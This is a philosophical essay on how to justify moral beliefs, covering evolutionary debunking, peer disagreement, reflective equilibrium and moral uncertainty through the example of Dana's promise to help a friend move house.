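*Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* defends Street against Vavova's charge that her argument leads to scepticism about everything. Street's side can also argue that Vavova's distinction leaves something out. Suppose Dana learns that she believes Napoleon had seventeen cousins only because a hypnotist spun a roulette wheel and planted whatever number came up. Even without evidence about Napoleon's family, she can see that she should drop the belief, because the way she acquired it had nothing to do with whether it was true.

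This example seems right, but it relies on what we know about roulette wheels and cousins. The wheel could easily have landed on another number, and nothing about it favored the true one. Whether natural selection was like that depends on whether survival, affection and freedom from pain have anything to do with what is good. Anyone who thinks they do will deny that evolution resembled a roulette wheel. The debunker will reply that this person isn't entitled to use that belief at this stage, which is the same disagreement Enoch and Street were left with.

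The comparison with perception also doesn't fully reassure realists. When we trust our eyes and study how they evolved, we find that animals that failed to see predators tended to get eaten, which explains why eyes are fairly accurate. When we trust our moral beliefs and study how they evolved, we can explain why people cooperate and love their children, but we have to add the claim that these things are good. Third-factor replies add that claim openly, but this doesn't make the two cases alike.

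### Ignoring the evidence

Dana also meets evidence against her moral beliefs whenever somebody disagrees with her, and she might try to dispose of it all at once. Suppose she knows that it is wrong to lie to dying patients. She could argue:

1. I know that it is wrong to lie to dying patients, so it is true that this is wrong.
2. Any evidence against something true is misleading.
3. So any evidence against my belief is misleading.
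4. I should ignore misleading evidence.
5. So I should ignore any evidence against my belief.

This is the dogmatism paradox, which Saul Kripke raised and Gilbert Harman discussed in a 1973 book. Unlike Smullyan's conceited reasoner, Dana assumes nothing about her general accuracy. She needs to know only one fact, which doesn't have to be a moral one. Vavova thinks realists who insist that their moral beliefs are true, and count themselves lucky, would be reasoning much like this dogmatist.

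Harman's solution is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose a nurse tells Dana about patients who asked not to hear bad news and died more peacefully for not hearing it. Even if Dana's belief is true, her reasons for it may no longer be good enough for knowledge. If they aren't, she can't rely on line 1 to dismiss what the nurse told her.

She could still decide beforehand, while she has the knowledge, never to speak to the nurse. But she would have to do the same for everything she takes herself to know. Like the author who expects mistakes in her own book, she should expect some of these beliefs to be false, and her policy would protect the false ones as effectively as the true ones. Refusing to listen is sometimes sensible. Nobody has to read every pamphlet in defence of slavery, but that is because the next one is unlikely to contain anything new, not because knowledge entitles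 us to disregard whatever counts against it.

### Judging one's critics

A more polite dogmatist would listen to the nurse and then think, "She says I'm wrong. But I'm right, so she must be a poor judge of these things." In 2007 the philosophers Adam Elga and David Christensen each defended an independence requirement that forbids this. Under it, Dana has to set aside her own reasoning about the matter in dispute when she decides how far to trust a critic.

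In Christensen's example, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they are usually equally good at sums, neither can fairly say, "It's $43, so you made the mistake." Elga adds that if this were fair, a person could discover that she was better than her friend just by collecting their disagreements and deciding each one in her own favor. Roxanne could use the same method to prove that her gauge was better than her neighbor's.

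In ethics it is less clear how much to set aside. When Dana and her friend disagree about Saturday, they still agree that friends matter, both know about the van, and each can see whether the other is tired or has something to gain. But suppose Dana disagrees about whether pain is bad with the alien philosopher, who is calm, well informed and good at logic. If Dana sets aside the badness of pain and everything that depends on it, she may have no reason left to think herself the better judge. Elga noticed a similar difficulty about abortion. People who disagree about it tend to disagree about so much else that neither side has independent grounds for treating the other as an equal. This lets them keep their opinions, but it would also let fanatics keep theirs.

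Wedgwood (2010), in *The moral evil demons*, defends a special trust in one's own moral intuitions. Dana's intuition that lying to the dying is wrong can lead her directly to believe it. The nurse's intuition can't, because Dana can only learn that the nurse has it and then decide what to make of that fact. Wedgwood therefore thinks Dana can rationally have a basic trust in her own intuitions that she doesn't extend to the nurse's. Finding out they disagree may make her less confident, but she can rationally keep her belief.

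Andreas Mogensen rejects this asymmetry in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*. He argues that because we trust our own moral intuitions without positive evidence that they are reliable, we must trust other people's in the same way. So when a disagreement comes down to conflicting intuitions, he thinks both sides should suspend judgement. He adds that they would not have to if they owed each other's intuitions no such trust, so his dispute with Wedgwood depends on whether they owe it.

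Suppose Roxanne's car has a second petrol gauge on the passenger's side. The two gauges disagree, and she has never tested either. It would be strange for her to trust the one on her own side just because it is easier to see. Wedgwood is right that Dana has to start from her own intuitions, since nobody else's can move her in the same way. This explains why she relies on them, but it doesn't make them any more likely to be true.

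Mogensen's view also has an awkward consequence. If the alien's love of pain is a brute intuition, Dana seems to have to suspend judgement about whether torture is wrong. The people she is likely to meet pose less of a problem, because if she trusts everyone's intuitions by default, nearly all of theirs support her view of torture. But people are much more divided over abortion and eating meat, and if those disputes do come down to intuitions, a great many people should suspend judgement about them.

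Setiya's view gives a different result, because he holds that the evidence favors whoever is right. The suffering of slaves is evidence that slavery is wrong, so the abolitionist could justifiably dismiss the slaveholder's opinion, but not vice versa. Setiya objects to any theory that lets people prefer their own beliefs because they are their own, which Kurth calls "epistemic egoism". Kurth wonders whether this is a fault, and notes that Allan Gibbard regards some deference to oneself as essential to normative life. Setiya's view gives the right verdict on the slaveholder. But like Weatherson's advice to Zania, it doesn't help someone who doesn't know whether she is on the right side, and the slaveholder will also think that the evidence favors him.

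Dana can make some progress on Saturday's promise without settling any of this. She reached her verdict late on Friday night, when she was tired and wanted to stay at home. Those facts would give her reason to doubt anyone else's verdict, and she can see that they apply to her without first deciding who is right about promises. So she has some reason to suspect a mistake, and a hundred past verdicts that agree with her moral sense don't remove it. She could think about the van again in the morning.

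## Whether a coherent moral outlook is thereby correct

When Dana thinks about the van again in the morning, she will probably compare her verdict about Saturday with her verdicts about other promises and any general rules about promising that she accepts. If they conflict, she will change whichever seems less secure. The philosopher John Rawls called the end state of this process reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this process is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and philosophers who argue from principles and examples are usually using it, even if they don't mention it.

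### How the method works

Rawls starts from considered judgements, which a person makes when she is able and calm enough to judge well and has nothing to gain from the answer, so Dana's Friday-night verdict wouldn't count.

Rawls also leaves out judgements that the person makes with little confidence, which is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who still faintly feels the appeal of equality and liberty. If he discards his faint judgements at the start, he loses the ones most likely to correct the others. *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt, 2022) therefore proposes dropping the entry conditions and letting people weigh all their judgements during the process.

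Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example based on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's trolley cases. Suppose Dana makes three judgements:

- A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- A bystander on a bridge must not push a man into the trolley's path to save the five.

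She then considers the principle that we must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. It explains her verdicts about the judge and the bridge, but it forbids diverting the trolley. She can give up her judgement about the trolley or change the principle, perhaps so that it forbids only *using* someone's death to save others. The body of the man on the bridge would stop the trolley, whereas the workman's death would not help save anyone.

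Freivogel uses a computer model of this process, which scores each combination of judgements and principles:

score = 0.55 × fit + 0.35 × system + 0.10 × faithfulness

"Fit" measures how well the judgements match what the principles imply. "System" is higher when a few principles imply a lot, and "faithfulness" measures how close the person stays to her starting judgements. With these weights, the model drops the judgement about diverting the trolley, though it included only the simple principle and not the revised one. Dana could have kept all three judgements by treating them as a list of separate principles, but one principle that covers every case is more systematic.

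A *narrow* equilibrium matches principles to a person's starting judgements and allows only minor tidying. A *wide* one also requires her to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, such as psychology and economics. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, finds it plausible that philosophers moved to the wide version to forestall the complaint that the method is too conservative.

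In a wide equilibrium, everything is open to revision. But Norman Daniels, who developed the idea after Rawls, adds that the outside theories need some support of their own. If Dana accepts a theory of human nature only because it fits her view of promises, the theory can't give that view any further support.

### Maps that agree

Yudkowsky defends the search for coherence by comparing beliefs to street maps. Five accurate maps of a city agree because there is only one city, so if two maps put the station in different streets, at least one is wrong. But five copies of an invented map agree just as well. Agreement is strong evidence when the maps could easily have disagreed, as when five surveyors work separately. Someone seeking equilibrium is more like a single mapmaker who keeps altering each map to match the rest, so the agreement they reach is weaker evidence.

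Conflict among moral beliefs is often more informative than coherence. In an essay about why anyone should systematize ethics, Carlsmith discusses three claims that many people find plausible: that it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally significant difference between the two cases. Someone who accepts all three and compares them for the first time learns that at least one is false, but not which one.

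The comparison with maps assumes that moral truth exists independently of anyone's outlook, as a city exists independently of its maps. Some anti-realists say instead that moral truth just is whatever a person would believe at the end of reflection. A fully coherent outlook would then be correct if her reflection ended there. Carlsmith objects that this sort of inquiry seems too unconstrained, because a person could come to believe that she should maximize the number of bricks, and this would be right simply because she kept believing it.

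This view improves on simple subjectivism, since Dana could be wrong on Friday night. But she still couldn't be wrong once she has finished reflecting, and it is hard to see why her last opinion should be infallible when her earlier ones weren't. A defender can answer that reflection removes mistakes of fact and logic. That is a good reason to prefer the later opinion, but only some moral mistakes are of those kinds.

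### The Anti-Inductors and Caligula

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, another of his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky imagines creatures called Anti-Inductors. We expect what has happened often to happen again, but they think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen next time. Their predictions nearly always fail. If we ask why they keep using this method, they say that it has never worked before, which by their reasoning makes it likely to work next time.

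By the Anti-Inductors' own rule, a long run of failures means that success is overdue, so each new failure is a further reason to trust their method. Their method therefore supports itself at least as well as ours does. But the sun keeps rising when they have planned for darkness, which harms them even though they can't learn from it. Anyone who reasons as we do can see what has gone wrong.

A moral outlook can be just as self-supporting without any such failures. Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, also discussed by Street, wants only to make others suffer. He chooses torture because he knows it hurts, and his predictions about his victims are correct. He would score about as high as anyone can in Freivogel's model, because his single principle covers every case and all his judgements fit it, and he has never had to revise any of them. A kind person who feels torn between honesty and mercy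 would score lower. If coherence were what made a moral outlook correct, Caligula's would be more correct than hers.

We might doubt that anyone could be both so strange and so coherent. Street also discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain except on future Tuesdays. Suppose he books an agonizing operation for a Tuesday and starts to regret it when Tuesday arrives. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to Street, credits her with pointing out that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict. So an outlook that sounds coherent when stated in one sentence may turn out not to be when we fill in the details. But Caligula's desires don't change from day to day, so this kind of conflict doesn't show that his outlook is incoherent.

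Street's view and Ventham's desire-based theory both imply that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have most reason to torture people. Street thinks this is easier to accept once we picture how unlike a human being such a Caligula would have to be. Perhaps it is, but his victims would suffer like anyone else's, and most people call the torture wrong because of what happens to them. Even on Street's view, the rest of us would have strong reason to stop him.

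### Following the method from a terrible start

Caligula is an extreme case, but Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that the method also fails with a single abhorrent belief. Their example, as Rechnitzer and Schmidt quote it, is the judgement "One is morally required to occasionally kill randomly." Someone could make this judgement calmly and confidently, wanting to get the right answer and expecting to gain nothing from it, so it would count as a considered judgement. If he kept it and adjusted everything that conflicted with it, he could reach equilibrium without breaking any rule of the method.

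Kelly and McGrath contrast him with a scientist who begins with baseless assumptions about fruit flies. They say the assumptions will not survive if the scientist applies the best methods correctly. They conclude that reflective equilibrium can justify beliefs only if some of the starting judgements are already reasonable. The most interesting question is then what makes those judgements reasonable, and we don't answer it by searching for equilibrium.

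Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that this objection focuses on the starting points and barely covers what happens next. To reach a wide equilibrium, the man has to find general principles that support his belief and fit them to what he knows about the world, rather than simply decide to keep the belief whatever happens. He must also consider the views of people he regards as his equals or as experts, and answer their arguments. There are many arguments against random killing, for example from human rights or the Golden Rule, and it is hard to think of one in its favor with plausible premises. Rechnitzer and Schmidt can't prove that the belief would never survive this process, but they think its survival is extremely unlikely.

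They also deny that this possibility alone discredits the method. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle sounded absurd too, and we could never correct our beliefs with a method that excluded whatever seems absurd at first. If the belief in random killing did survive, they say, we would be able to explain why we had been wrong to reject it.

The reply works well for the man Kelly and McGrath describe, provided he is otherwise ordinary. If he loves his children, resents being attacked and thinks that people need reasons for what they do to each other, those commitments will count against random killing, and he can't easily give them all up to save one peculiar belief. But then the correction comes mostly from his other starting judgements. Rechnitzer and Schmidt acknowledge that their verdict depends on empirical assumptions about people's moral commitments. Caligula has no such commitments, so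 every argument against torture that he meets depends on a premise he rejects, such as that other people's pain counts against an act.

Consulting other people, as the method requires, has a similar limit. Others can point out what someone has missed, which is probably the best protection most of us have against our own odd ideas. But each person decides whom to treat as an equal or an expert. A slaveholder who consulted the neighbors he respected would have heard much support for slavery, including some learned arguments. He would have needed to listen to the slaves, whose views his outlook led him to dismiss.

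In a footnote, Rechnitzer and Schmidt concede that if the killing judgement ended up in someone's wide equilibrium, it would be reasonable for that person to accept it. They add that other people could reach a different equilibrium and act accordingly. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon, who also defends the method, holds that a person can be well informed and search conscientiously for equilibrium without being justified in accepting the resulting principles. We can still ask where that person's judgements went wrong.

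Scanlon's position seems better, because it lets us criticize the man's judgements as well as his reasoning. Both defenders claim only that a person who has compared her beliefs, looked for contradictions and listened to objections usually has a more credible view than she had before, not that equilibrium guarantees truth. The example of Caligula doesn't refute this claim, but it does show that how often the claim holds depends on where people start.

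### The gift of a good starting point

Gibbard (2007) asks in a lecture why, if moral reasoning strings together intuitions, we should trust the ones it starts from. Some, such as that it is wrong to torture people for fun, seem so clear that they hardly need stating, but Caligula presumably finds his own starting point just as clear.

Yudkowsky answers that reflection works for a mind that starts with a core of truth, because it can use its better beliefs to find and correct its worse ones. Without that core, more reflection only makes the mind's errors more consistent. The Anti-Inductors have this problem because they started with a bad prior (a starting assumption about what is likely). Nobody chooses their prior, so he thinks we were lucky with ours. Evolution was not aimed at goodness, yet it produced creatures who love their children, pity strangers and enjoy fairness. He regards this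 starting point as a gift that we can now improve.

An obvious objection is that Caligula would say the same. He could marvel that blind evolution had given him a love of screams, and feel lucky that he wasn't born kind. Yudkowsky agrees that Caligula would say this, but says he would be wrong.

This follows from what we already believe, though it may sound stubborn. If torture is wrong because of what it does to people, then someone who praises torture is mistaken, however sincerely he uses our words. Like Obert's answer about the imagined murderer, this isn't self-endorsement. But it isn't evidence that we are right, and neither were the third-factor replies to Street.

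It is also odd to call ourselves lucky that our values roughly match the standard that "right" names, because on Yudkowsky's account our values determined which standard that is. A Pebblesorter could be equally amazed that evolution had led his people to care about prime numbers. Calling ourselves lucky makes better sense as a comparison of outcomes. Evolution could have produced creatures who were indifferent to each other's pain, and it is good that it didn't, mainly for the people who would otherwise have suffered.

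Even so, a core of truth may not be enough. Many slaveholders loved their children, pitied strangers of their own color and had firm views about fairness. If Yudkowsky is right, they had what they needed to discover that slavery was wrong, but many died without discovering it. So having the gift gives Dana a reason to keep reflecting, but it doesn't assure her that any particular conclusion is right, including the one she reached on Friday.

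### When the order of the arguments matters

So far Caligula and Dana have reached different outlooks because they started with different views. But one person might also reach different outlooks from the same starting views, depending on which case she hears first. Suppose Dana hears about the trolley first and concludes that we should always save the greater number. When she later hears about the judge and the rioters, she may decide that framing an innocent person is wrong only because it would destroy trust in the courts. Now suppose she hears about the judge first and concludes that we must never kill an innocent person. She may then decide that the bystander must not divert the trolley.

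Either outlook could become stable. If every stable outlook were correct, diverting the trolley would be both permissible and impermissible. Someone could avoid the contradiction by making moral truth relative to the order in which a person happened to hear things, but hardly anyone would find that attractive.

Empirical evidence supports this worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, in which the order and wording of cases affected the judgements of professional philosophers. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. A defender of wide equilibrium can reply that people should take this finding into account like any other. That is sensible, but Dana could know that order matters and still not know which order has misled her.

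Freivogel's simulations give some idea of how often equilibria differ, at least among artificial agents who consider seven meaningless sentences and a few randomly generated arguments. Of the 13,621 starting points that led to a full equilibrium, 10,440, or about 77 per cent, led to only one. The rest could lead to several, because the model sometimes found two adjustments equally good and chose between them at random. The order of the arguments didn't vary, so this divergence has a different source from Dana's. When two agents began with different judgements and each had a single possible equilibrium, they reached the same one in about 27 per cent of cases.

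The process did bring agents closer together. Of the compared pairs, 7 per cent had compatible judgements at the start and 31 per cent at the end. In another set of simulations, which tried every possible starting point, a typical run reduced 870 sets of judgements to 22. Freivogel reasonably concludes that "anything goes" is false of whole outlooks. But in all 30 of the randomly generated structures, coherence ruled out no individual belief, since every sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium and so did its negation.

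These agents never talked to each other, and real people might converge more if they did. However, *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* describes a model of a whole community that rarely settled on a small number of equilibria, even though every agent reached one and the model placed many constraints on how they deliberated. Models this simple can't show how often human beings would agree, but they give us reason not to assume that agreement will come by itself if everyone thinks carefully enough.

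In 2008, readers who doubted that Yudkowsky's account picks out a single standard argued about the same problem. One suspected that the first few arguments someone heard could permanently divert her values. Another replied that the order of the arguments is arbitrary, so any effect it has on the outcome is an error to correct, just as we would reverse the effects of the murder pill.

That reply works if Dana can tell which outcome is the error. A third reader doubted that she always could. Her present values are incomplete and not entirely consistent, so two different outlooks might both be legitimate developments of them, and her present values would not favor either one.

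Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed there would be a single outcome. He was defending a proposal for a powerful AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He said that where their wishes would diverge, the AI should act only on the parts they share, and should keep acceptable options open instead of choosing for them.

This is a sensible policy for a machine, but it leaves a gap in his theory of "right". If the word refers to a standard that includes the arguments that would move Dana, and hearing those arguments in different orders would lead her to opposite conclusions about the trolley, then her standard may not settle whether the bystander may divert it. The gap needn't affect many other moral questions. As one of the readers observed, people whose values differ in other ways still nearly all agree that it is bad to slaughter three-year-olds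 at random, and presumably no order of arguments would persuade many of them otherwise.

Scanlon advises two people who reach different equilibria to find where their reasoning diverged and ask which of them made the better decision there. Dana can do something similar by herself, by imagining that she had heard about the judge before the trolley and asking whether she would still find her principle convincing. If she wouldn't, she accepted it partly because of the order in which she heard the stories, which has nothing to do with what the bystander is permitted to do.

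## Learning what is right without certifying oneself

Dana's moral judgement may depend on how tired she is, which story she heard first and what helped her ancestors have children. She could respond by refusing to trust her judgement at all. Yudkowsky took this position in 1999, when he was convinced that he knew nothing about morality. For all he knew, it required human extinction, and if it did, he saw no virtue in resisting. He didn't think he could trust his moral feelings, because evolution had produced them. He expected a superintelligent machine to work out the answer instead.

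He later saw that this plan couldn't start unless somebody gave the machine a procedure for finding out what is right, or a procedure for finding such a procedure. A person who knows nothing about morality has no reason to think that careful argument would work better than a Ouija board, and wouldn't recognize the right answer if the machine printed it.

His reason for distrusting his feelings had a similar fault. Evolution looks like a poor moral guide because it favors cruelty wherever cruelty helps an organism reproduce, and we already think cruelty is bad. Someone who discards all his moral beliefs has to discard that one too, and then he has no objection to evolution as a guide.

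Yudkowsky adds an argument from the philosopher Donald Davidson. If a man thinks that beavers are white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds, he has no beliefs about beavers, true or false. Likewise, a person who had no true moral beliefs wouldn't be thinking about morality at all. This is less convincing, because the man could have picked up the word "beaver" from people who know the animals well, and then he would have beliefs about beavers that were very wrong. But he would still need some way to recognize a correction, even if it were only knowing whom to ask.

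Even if Dana distrusted all her moral beliefs, she would still have to decide whether to turn up on Saturday. So she has to start from some of those beliefs and stay ready to revise them, without vouching for all of them at once.

### Three habits

**People should act on particular reasons and give those reasons when asked.** If someone asks Dana why she is going, she should say that her friend has nobody else to help her, not that she has concluded she ought to go. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, observes that someone who believes P normally follows the rule "If P, do A", not "If you believe that P, do A". Both rules lead to the same act as long as the belief doesn't change, but checking whether they apply is different. Dana has to find out about her friend to check whether the friend has nobody else, but she only has to consult herself to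 check whether she *believes* it, and the answer will be yes even if the belief is false.

This habit rules out the argument she gave her flatmate on Friday night. It also rules out the six-line proof that breaking her promise is right, since "if I judge it right, it is right" is never among her reasons.

**A method is worth endorsing only if you can specify it and have tested it.** One of Dana's methods is to imagine being on the receiving end. She could write it down for someone else to use without mentioning her other conclusions, so trusting it is closer to PA+1 than to Self-PA. She has also tested it, because she once used it to conclude that she shouldn't read her sister's letters, even though she wanted to. If a method had only ever supported what she wanted to do, she wouldn't know whether it could catch a mistake. Testing also shows where a method fails. For example, a judge who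 imagined being each burglar he sentenced might never send anyone to prison.

**Some ways of finding out what is right should outrank your present verdict.** Dana already lets the cinema's listings overrule her memory of when a film starts. She could likewise decide that what she thinks is right when rested replaces what she thought was right when tired. Without some such ranking, she will dismiss every challenge to a verdict because it conflicts with that verdict.

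A reader in a later discussion of *No License To Be Human* doubted that anyone could do this. If a moral test went against his present judgement, he would probably judge the test flawed, just as he would reject a calculator that kept giving 2 + 2 = 5. The comparison also suggests an answer. We reject that calculator because we are surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than we are of any machine, but we trust a calculator that gets easy sums right over ourselves on 4,817 × 392. Dana can likewise reject a test that counts torture as right, and still accept the result of a test that gets the clear cases right over her own judgement about Saturday.

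### Saturday morning

At eight o'clock Dana goes back to the promise. On Friday night she was certain that staying at home was right. When she asks herself why, ruling out "because I decided it was", she finds two reasons. She was tired, and two years ago the same friend didn't turn up when Dana moved house. She has slept since, so only the second reason is left, along with her principle that promises to people who have let her down don't count.

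She imagines being the friend, standing beside a van that has to go back by two. She would be furious, though she might also feel she deserved it. So the method counts against the principle but doesn't refute it.

Then Dana rings her brother, whose opinion she decided long ago to take seriously in quarrels with friends, because he tells her when she is being petty. He says that if she felt that way, she should have said no when the friend asked. She hadn't thought of this, and it makes her less sure of the principle. The point itself persuades her, and it would be just as good if she had read it in a magazine.

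By nine o'clock she is rested and about 70 per cent confident that the promise doesn't bind her, whereas on Friday she was certain. If she does what she thinks is most likely to be right, she will still stay at home.

### Acting while unsure

Many philosophers think that she should also consider how bad it would be if she were wrong. Suppose that if her principle is true, staying at home is mildly good, because she gets a rest and wrongs nobody. Call that +1. If the principle is false, staying at home is gravely wrong, which we can call −10. Going to help scores 0 either way. The expected moral value of staying at home is then:

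0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = 0.7 − 3 = −2.3

This is worse than 0, so she should go. If she instead reasons that she has accepted the principle and that her judgement is accurate, she counts only the +1 and stays at home. In effect, she treats 70 per cent confidence as 100 per cent. With these values, she would have to be more than 10/11 (about 91 per cent) confident for staying at home to be the better choice.

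The same numbers give the value of further thought. Suppose another hour of thinking would settle the question for certain. There is a 70 per cent chance that she could then stay at home with a clear conscience (+1) and a 30 per cent chance that she would go (0). The average is 0.7, compared with 0 if she goes now, so the hour is worth spending if its downsides total less than 0.7.

The calculation needs care when moral and factual uncertainty are connected. Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, imagines that an honest angel who knows what is good brings Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She knows that the box contains one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip, and she is evenly split between two moral theories. On the first, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip −2. On the second, the values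 are reversed. If she treats each creature as equally likely whichever theory is true, opening the box scores −0.5 on both theories. But she knows that opening it will be good, so the box must contain an azzip if the first theory is true and a buzzip if the second is. The correct score is therefore +1.

Podgorski argues that those who take moral uncertainty into account can make this correction fairly easily. Those who think only factual uncertainty matters have no similarly easy solution, because they don't let Heloise's doubts about the theories affect the calculation.

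### Where do the numbers come from?

Dana's result depends on the −10 she gave to doing wrong. If she had chosen −2, staying at home would have scored 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1, and she could have stayed. Elizabeth Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, explains why such numbers can be hard to justify. Suppose someone is torn between utilitarianism, which requires her to push one person in front of a train to save five, and Kant's ethics, which forbids it. The two theories have no common unit for comparing how bad it is for a utilitarian to let five people die with how bad it is for a Kantian to kill one.

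William MacAskill proposes treating the theories like voters. But if each theory simply gets votes in proportion to Dana's confidence in it, staying at home wins by 70 to 30, no matter how terrible it is according to the minority theory. Dana has a better option because the two views she is torn between agree about nearly everything except this promise. On both views, a morning's rest has value, and it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has never let her down. She can use the points they agree on as a common measure. A person torn between two whole theories has much less to go on and may have to settle for a rough range.

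Harman's main objection is that the approach gives weight to moral views that deserve none. Suppose Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90 per cent sure that he ought to. But he has been listening to a speaker who says that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong, and he is 10 per cent sure the speaker is right. If he scores the lessons at +1 on his own view and −20 on the speaker's, their expected value is −1.1, so on this approach he should refuse. Harman thinks he should teach her, and that Sue could rightly resent a refusal. She adds that on this approach, someone who is *certain* of a false moral view ought to act on it.

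Sepielli replies that what matters is how likely it actually is that women have a "proper role" that excludes driving, not how likely Bob thinks it is, and Sepielli puts that probability at about zero. The rest of us are right to say this about Bob, but it helps Bob less, because when he asks himself how likely the speaker is to be right, he will answer 10 per cent. He could lower that figure by asking what harm the lessons would do to anyone. Hedging can't lower it, because hedging is only a way of deciding what to do given the confidence he already has.

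Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, thinks the whole search for a theory of how to act under moral uncertainty is doomed. One of his reasons is that moral facts, unlike many ordinary facts, are in principle accessible to everyone, so ignorance of them is arguably no excuse. They may be accessible in principle, but Dana has to decide before the van leaves and may not have worked them out by then.

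### Doubting the decision rule

Dana might also doubt that she should be multiplying confidence by value at all. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, turns this doubt into a regress. He imagines a woman who is choosing between options B, C and D, and divides her confidence among three moral theories. An option is permissible according to a theory if it scores 0 or more. (There is also an option A, which is what she really ought to do, but she is convinced that it would be horrible.)

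| Option | Theory X (50%) | Theory Y (10%) | Theory Z (40%) | Chance of being permissible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 60% | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 50% | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 40% | −1 |

(Weatherson gives the expected value of D as −2, a slip that doesn't affect the ranking.)

The philosopher Ted Lockhart would tell her to choose B, which is most likely to be permissible. Sepielli would tell her to choose D, which has the highest expected value. She can't decide between these rules, so she adopts another, which is to avoid whatever either ranks last. That leaves C, which neither recommends. She could doubt her new rule as well. Weatherson concludes that every theory must at some point hold people to a standard they may sincerely reject. He thinks it might as well be a standard about what is really valuable, rather than a technical one about handling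 doubt.

He is right that no rule can cover every doubt, including doubts about itself, but Dana doesn't need such a rule to decide about Saturday. Under Lockhart's rule, she should help because helping is certainly permissible. She should also help if she goes by expected value. Under My Favourite Theory, the rule that people should follow the moral theory they find most likely, she should stay at home. She can ask which rule is more sensible when one mistake would be much worse than the other, and stop when more thought seems unlikely to change her answer.

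It seems that a person can make a reasonable attempt to do right without being certain that no better attempt was available. Sepielli requires more certainty than necessary. He holds that an act can't count as my best try at doing right unless I am sure that it is, which would leave anyone who doubts the rules without a best try.

### Is it a fetish?

Weatherson's other objection is about motives. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener, not arsenic. Martha is fairly sure that eating steak is morally permissible. Weatherson thinks that Carla mustn't use the bottle even if it contains sweetener, but that Martha may eat her steak if eating meat is in fact permissible.

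Carla's caution would come from concern for the people who will eat the cake. Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and in Weatherson's example she has no duty to. So Weatherson thinks she could refuse the steak only out of a desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. The philosopher Michael Smith called being moved by this desire alone a fetish, because good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the well-being of those around them.

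If Weatherson is right, Dana can't hedge and also let particular reasons move her. Sepielli argues in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* (2016) that she can do both. Martha may be moved by the cow's suffering itself, though less strongly than if she were certain that it mattered. Similarly, someone who drives to a shop that may be closed is going for the groceries, not out of any special interest in probabilities. Dana is moved by the thought of her friend alone with the van.

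Sepielli has two further replies. The first is that a person who knows she is unsure and doesn't hedge has to take what he calls a "leap of faith", which is hardly more admirable. The second is that a bad motive for hedging wouldn't show that hedging is wrong. We don't tell a vain donor to keep his money just because he would be giving it away to impress people.

Sepielli seems right about Martha. Weatherson's better example is the dean of a medical school who is considering a research plan. The dean and his ethics committee agree about everything the plan would do and whom it would affect. They also agree that it violates Kant's categorical imperative, but only a minority of the committee think that this makes it wrong. Weatherson doubts that the minority's opinion should make any difference to the dean. If the dean has never cared about the categorical imperative, it is hard to see what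 could move him except a concern with rightness as such. But most people's moral doubts are about things they can care about directly, such as animals and promises.

### If there are no moral facts

Dana's 70 per cent is supposed to be her confidence that a moral principle is true. If there are no moral facts, it is less clear what the figure could be.

Suppose Dana is 40 per cent confident of error theory, and divides the other 60 per cent between her two views of the promise in the same proportions as before. Error theory gives her no reason to go or stay, so it adds nothing to either side. The total is 0.42 × 1 + 0.18 × (−10) = −1.38. This is closer to zero than −2.3, but she should still go. She would have nothing to weigh only if she were certain that error theory is true.

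If moral truth depends on a person's own values, she can be unsure what those values imply, or what she would value if she knew more and had thought for longer. Expressivists still have to explain what moral confidence is before they can use the calculation.

All these views face a difficulty if further reflection wouldn't lead Dana to any single answer. Her 70 per cent would then not be an estimate of anything, and more thinking wouldn't change that. At some point she would have to decide what sort of friend to be. But she should look for an answer before concluding that there is none, because that conclusion is also convenient for her.

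### Rules for when one's reasoning can't be trusted

Hedging assumes that Dana's estimates are honest, and sometimes they won't be. Yudkowsky's *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) describes how revolutionaries often start out believing that they are better than the corrupt rulers they want to replace, and then power corrupts them too. He suggests that humans may have evolved this way because ancestors who sincerely believed in their own virtue, took power and then abused it left more descendants. If so, a person's feeling that they would rule well is weak evidence that they would.

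Suppose 1,000 people could cheat their way to power, and 10 of them would do good with it. All 10 feel that they would, but so do 300 of the others. Someone who has the feeling has only about a 3 per cent chance of being right. The numbers are invented, but the chance will be low whenever many more people have the feeling than would do good.

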